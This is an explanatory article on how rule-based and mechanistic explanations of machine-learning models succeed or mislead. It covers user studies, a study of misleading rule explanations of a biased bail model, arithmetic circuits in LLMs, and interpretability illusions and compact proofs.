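People may prefer longer rules partly because they misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include everyone in either group, but a rule about "friends and colleagues" covers only people who are both. A reader who makes this mistake will think extra conditions widen a rule, when in fact they narrow it. The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, who had to pass a quiz that included questions about "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms.

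When the quiz included these questions, the failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Many untrained readers may therefore misread rules with several conditions. For mushrooms, something else must also make longer rules appealing. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that a rule listing many typical properties can be more convincing than one that relies on a single telling sign. They also cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short.

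### Understanding and better decisions

A 2021 Dutch experiment measured both people's understanding and their decisions. An imaginary system advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, based on facts such as planned exercise or hours of sleep. One group saw rules that gave the threshold at which the advice would change, another saw similar past cases, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the rules correctly described the system.

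Among the 45 participants in the first part, those who saw rules were much better at identifying the fact that had decided the advice, but not significantly better at predicting the advice in new situations. They rated their understanding higher than people without explanations did. Across all participants, however, these ratings were almost uncorrelated with correct predictions.

In the second part, 45 other participants had to decide whether to follow the system's advice, which was right only two thirds of the time. Participants who saw rules and those who saw examples both followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanations, but neither group made significantly more correct decisions. The evidence that rules increased compliance is weak, because the effect became significant only after the researchers excluded one participant who had rarely followed the advice. With about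 15 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in decisions, but it does not support the idea that a correct and readable rule is enough to help people notice when a system is wrong.

### Trust in a model that people would reject

Rules can also lead people to accept a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) demonstrated this with law students and a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students which facts such a model should use. The students were clearest about excluding race and gender, and they most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

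They then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two wanted facts. The model was itself a set of rules, so they could show it to some students directly. They also produced three rule sets that imitated it, and measured fidelity on defendants not used to build them. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one imitation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

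| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups were very large. The students' comments showed that they judged the model mainly by whether the explanations mentioned race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

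The imitations could leave out race and gender because other facts are correlated with them, as "refund" was with exclamation marks. Suppose a model labels all 50 members of one ethnic group risky and 50 other defendants safe. One district is home to 49 of the group's members and one of the other defendants. The rule "lives in this district, so risky" agrees with the model on 98 of the 100 defendants. It disagrees on the two people whose address doesn't match their group, and only such people show whether the model uses ethnicity or address. Testing the rule on more defendants from the same population doesn't help, because the correlation holds for them too. If the correlation were perfect, the rule would have a fidelity of 100%.

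Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general result. Let $d$ be how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. Let $r$ be how often the model disagrees with the closest substitute that avoids the objectionable facts, and let $a$ be the fidelity lost when an explanation of that substitute must meet the user's wishes about which facts to include. If the user accepts disagreement up to $t$, an acceptable-looking but misleading explanation exists whenever

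$$d + 2r + a \le t$$

For example, if $d$ and $r$ are both 1% and $a$ is 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%, so a user who accepts 5% disagreement can be misled. The value of $r$ is small when the remaining facts almost reveal a person's race or gender.

These explanations were designed to mislead, but explanations can also mislead by accident. Someone with good intentions might remove race from the list of possible conditions, and the rule learner would then use whatever is correlated with race. The 70% result shows that leaving out the objectionable facts was enough to win over most students, even without adding the wanted ones. An imitation can also wrongly suggest that a model uses race, as Rudin thinks may have happened with COMPAS.

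Letting people question the model may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. The test was very small, and this approach works only if the tool includes the conditions users are worried about.

### What a better study would measure

Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects in the research they reviewed. They recommend user studies, or tests designed around auditors' needs, wherever symbolic explanations support high-stakes decisions.

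A good study of the shop's review classifier would recruit the staff who handle reviews. Everyone would see the same reviews and labels, but only some would see the rules. They would then predict the labels of new reviews, including ones the classifier gets wrong and ones that contain "refund" without an exclamation mark. The "refund" reviews would show that the "refund" rule is misleading.

The researchers would measure decisions by asking staff which labels to accept. They would separately count how many correct and incorrect labels staff accept, since an explanation that makes people accept more of both hasn't improved their judgment. They would also ask how much people liked the rules, but report this separately.

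Such a study would need to be large. Hase and Bansal collected 181 responses for anchors on text, which gave a margin of error of about 9 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take roughly nine times as many responses, or about 1,600. These should come from many people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

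## Why a short rule can misstate what a network does

People can apply a rule perfectly and still mispredict what a network does, because the rule itself may be wrong. More data or a better search would fix some of these errors. Others are harder to avoid, because the network's behavior may be too complex to describe in a few lines.

### Many small effects

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a short rule, since children learn a compact method that always works. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a method in four LLMs with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They found thousands of neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern.

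Researchers located the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic by copying activity from one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", into another, such as "226 − 68 =", and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get the arithmetic right.

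One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, to patterns of digits, or to problems with two identical numbers. To see how such patterns can combine, suppose three neurons each add one point to the numbers that fit their pattern (the last two are invented):

| Pattern | Numbers that gain a point |
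|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 150, 151, 152 … 180 |
| Result ends in 8 | … 148, 158, 168 … |
| Result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | … 155, 158, 161 … |

Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, gets all three points, although none of the neurons singles it out.

Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of pattern. When they ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by only 29 points on average, because other neurons still contributed to the right answer. A rule about one type of neuron can therefore be true even though the model can usually answer correctly without those neurons.

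The model's mistakes are also hard to express as rules. On average, problems it got wrong matched more of these neurons than problems it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. Predicting the mistakes would require knowing how strongly each neuron pushes, which an if-then rule leaves out.

### Circles or heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied similar models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the models represent each number as a position on a line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models add two numbers by rotating around these circles, a method called the "Clock" algorithm.

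On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. The largest circle and the line give the approximate size of the sum, and the smaller circles make it precise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the model's internal activity for a number with a formula using only the circles and the line, which had most of the real activity's effect on the answer. In GPT-J, they also replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas based on the circles, which kept about 75% of the performance. They could not find the step that combines two angles into one, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

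*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps in this research, one that sees algorithms and one that sees heuristics. Their findings are more compatible than these labels imply. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 8 follows a narrow pattern, but we would expect the same pattern from a neuron that reads a position on a circle with period 10.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that both descriptions can fit the same neurons, which look like heuristics individually but perform addition as a group. In one feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in a group push in different directions on one circle, and their combined push points to the sum. Ablating these 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while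 ablating all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

The model uses the same neurons for questions about months. When asked which month is six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

Some of the disagreement remains. Feucht and colleagues examined addition in a single model, while Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations. Nikankin and colleagues also consider circles only part of the mechanism. Finding circles in a model doesn't prove that it calculates with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in what they have learned to do with them.

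In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama 3 models use a shared set of neurons for problems written in symbols, words and Python. The mechanism therefore looks more general than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. But they sorted the neurons into Nikankin and colleagues' categories, so their result can't show which description is better. The mechanism a network learns also depends on its training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network trained only on multiplication that does represent the carried digit, as in the school method.

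Neither account gives a short rule that predicts the model well. The rule "GPT-J answers with the correct sum" is short, but its fidelity on Kantamneni and Tegmark's problems is 80.5%, the share GPT-J answers correctly. Rules about single neurons are closer to the cause, but there are many neurons, and MechaRule found good rules for only 399 of the 1,749 influential ones it identified.

### What brevity costs

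Small effects can add up quickly, as in a hypothetical model where one pattern determines the output on 70% of texts and fifty other patterns determine it on 0.6% each. No two patterns apply to the same text. Each pattern has a rule with 95% precision, and texts without a rule count as disagreements.

The rule for the main pattern gives a fidelity of 70% × 0.95 = 66.5%. Each further rule adds 0.6% × 0.95, or 0.57 points:

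| Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% |
| 10 | 71.6% |
| 42 | 89.9% |
| 43 | 90.4% |
| 51 | 95.0% |

Reaching 90% therefore takes 43 rules. With a default that was right on half of the uncovered texts, one rule would give 81.5%, but reaching 90% would still take 33 rules.

A broader condition, such as "the customer is unhappy", could replace several rules at once, but at the cost of vagueness.

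Real models differ in how much of their behaviour lies in such a long tail. Binder and colleagues needed hundreds of rules to imitate BERT at all closely, while Huang and colleagues decompiled some small transformers into three lines.

### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

An explanation that matches a network on every familiar text may still fail on unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers trained to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The networks appeared to compute each bracket's nesting depth, then find the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

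The researchers simplified the numbers that the second attention layer compares, keeping only the few dimensions along which they varied most. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

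They think the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. As an extreme case, suppose it kept only whether the depth is odd or even. After "([{}]", the next closing bracket should be ")". A network that uses the exact depth selects the latest opening bracket at depth 1, which is "(", and answers correctly. A network that uses only odd or even selects the latest opening bracket at any odd depth, which is the "{" at depth 3, and answers "}". On texts nested at most two deep, the two networks would always give the same answer.

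A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the attention layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Anyone relying on it would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Larger transformers trained on Java code gave similar results. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the next character belonged to a word that had already occurred. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to use the "Aunt Sally" copying mechanism, reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

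No such gap appeared for more deeply nested Java code, so unfamiliar inputs don't always produce one. These networks were far smaller than an LLM, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would cause larger errors.

### Several explanations for one network

A network may also have several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every such explanation in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can describe this as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". Both descriptions always give the same output, but they involve different intermediate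 steps.

The researchers first listed every part of the network that could do the task alone and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in these parts as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or". Each part had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from two logical formulas and swapped activity between inputs to find places in the network that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

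Larger networks had more explanations: the median number rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

That last result suggests that the task causes part of the problem. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, and many explanations can fit so few cases. A language model processes a far wider range of texts, which could rule out more explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

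Researchers also disagree about how much swapping activity in a network can prove. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that copying activity into a network can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the experiment misrepresents the usual mechanism. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. The dispute affects the arithmetic findings because Feucht and colleagues used a method of this type to locate the sums, although their ablations provide separate support.

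*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks work the same way, whatever that way is, which may be an easier question to answer. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so the test creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. It then checks whether the variants' internal numbers resemble those of their own original more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always do and 1 if they do only half the time, which means the test can't tell the networks apart.

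The test worked on transformers built from six handwritten programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. Pairs of variants of one program got high scores, pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01.

The researchers also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end in "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. One could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the result to a larger one. However, the test doesn't identify the method the models share, so researchers can't use it to choose among the 45,543 readings.

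### Explanations that reproduce every output

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University avoids the omissions of short rules by writing a complete explanation of a network's behavior on a single text. The group masks the text's phrases in every possible combination. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a sum of "and" and "or" patterns. An "and" pattern adds its weight when all its phrases are present, and an "or" pattern adds its weight when at least one is.

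With only "and" patterns, the weight of a set of phrases $S$ is

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the model's score when only the phrases in $T$ are visible. Suppose the score for "positive" is 0 with no words, −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +1 for "not bad". The two single words get weights of −1 and −2, and the pair gets 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4. Adding all three weights gives −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, the correct score for "not bad".

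This match is exact on every masked version of the text, but it is weak evidence about how the model works. A text with $n$ phrases has $2^n$ masked versions, and the formula has $2^n$ adjustable numbers, including the starting score, so it would fit an untrained network just as well.

Different sets of patterns can also fit the same scores exactly. Suppose the score rises by 1 when the input contains "cheap", "friendly" or both. A single "or" pattern with weight 1 fits, but so do three "and" patterns with weights of +1 for each word and −1 for the pair. Chen and colleagues choose the set with the smallest total weight, and write that the exact match only "partially guarantees" that the patterns are the ones the model uses.

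Their more substantial claim is that most weights are close to zero. They cite a proof that the number of important patterns grows roughly as $n^{1.5}$ to $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of phrases. For ten phrases, this suggests about 30 to 100 patterns instead of 1,024, which is far fewer but still a long explanation for one text. The explanation also depends on how people divide the text into phrases and on the neutral values the method learns as replacements for masked phrases.

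Chen and colleagues used the patterns to examine legal judgments by LLMs. In one case, Andy attacked Charlie with an axe, and Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. The model correctly gave "assault" for Andy, but patterns with "shovel" and "death" affected its score. The researchers judged over half of the patterns in the study unreasonable. Their standard may be too strict, since it rejects any "and" pattern that contains a phrase about the wrong person, and a careful reader also has to notice the shovel to work out that Bob used it.

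### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure what a short explanation loses. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. A simple explanation of how the networks do this is that the attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

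The researchers then used this explanation to prove that a network must be right at least a certain share of the time. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof without lowering the guarantee much. They measured length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check the proof:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
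| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because the proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 points, and two unexplained parts of the network could each reduce that lead by 1 point. Even if they never do so on the same input, the explanation doesn't rule it out, so the proof can't guarantee a correct answer. Gross and colleagues call this build-up of unexplained "noise" a key obstacle.

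A low guarantee may reflect a clumsy proof rather than a poor understanding of the network. Leaving out one mathematical technique lowered the guarantee from 70% to 35%, even though the proof took about as many operations and reflected no less understanding. A compact proof also isn't necessarily readable, because two million operations are few for a computer but many for a person. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) adds that people have so far written these proofs by hand, which makes the approach hard to apply to larger models.

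### When a short rule is good enough

Short rules can still be useful. The main rule for the invented model is right 95% of the time on 70% of texts. It misleads only if someone presents it as a description of the whole model. Similarly, Friedman and colleagues' simplified attention was a good description for brackets nested up to ten deep.

Authors can also list exceptions to a rule, as the absence rules for attention heads do. One of these adds "unless 'twitter' also occurs" to a rule about web addresses. Listing exceptions works well when a few of them account for most of the errors, but badly when there are fifty or when they occur only in texts that nobody has tested.

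How much detail a rule needs depends on its use. "Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly" is enough for someone who wants to know whether to trust its sums, since it got 98% of them right. A developer who wants to fix its mistakes with months needs more detail. Feucht and colleagues examined questions the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. They found that it had often computed the right sum, here 30, but failed to convert it to a month, so more training on addition would probably not help.

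Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar reply to their findings, which is that it may not matter which explanation is true if several predict the network's behavior and show how to control it. This is reasonable for a developer who can test each change. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because an explanation that predicts well can still hide something important, such as the use of race in the model that the law students trusted.

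### How to state a rule

Anyone who publishes a rule should therefore state which inputs it applies to, how often it is right on those inputs, and what happens when someone changes the feature it names. Here are two rules about the shop's review classifier, with invented test results. In this version, the classifier treats reviews shorter than five words differently.

| | "!", so negative | "refund", so negative |
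|---|---|---|
| Range | This shop's English reviews of five words or more | Same |
| Coverage | 40% | 40% |
| Precision on new reviews | 2,000 of 2,000 | 1,500 of 2,000 |
| Known exceptions | None within the range | Reviews without "!" |
| Remove it from 1,000 reviews labelled negative | 1,000 labels change | 0 labels change |
| Add it to 1,000 reviews labelled positive | 1,000 labels change | 0 labels change |

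A statement of the rule should include the number of reviews it was tested on, because 2,000 correct predictions are much stronger evidence than 20. It should also list the kinds of text on which nobody has tested the rule, such as reviews from another shop.

The last two rows are the intervention test, which exposes the "refund" rule as a mere correlation.

A rule about the inside of a network needs a similar test, and a comparison with cases to which the rule doesn't apply. Sovrano and colleagues call the difference selectivity:

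$$\text{selectivity} = \text{share changed where the rule applies} - \text{share changed elsewhere}$$

Suppose the rule is that a neuron matters for problems with a minus sign. If ablating the neuron changes the outcome of 60% of subtraction problems and 2% of other problems, the selectivity is 58 percentage points, which supports the rule. If ablation changes 60% of outcomes in both groups, the neuron matters, but no more for problems with a minus sign than for others.
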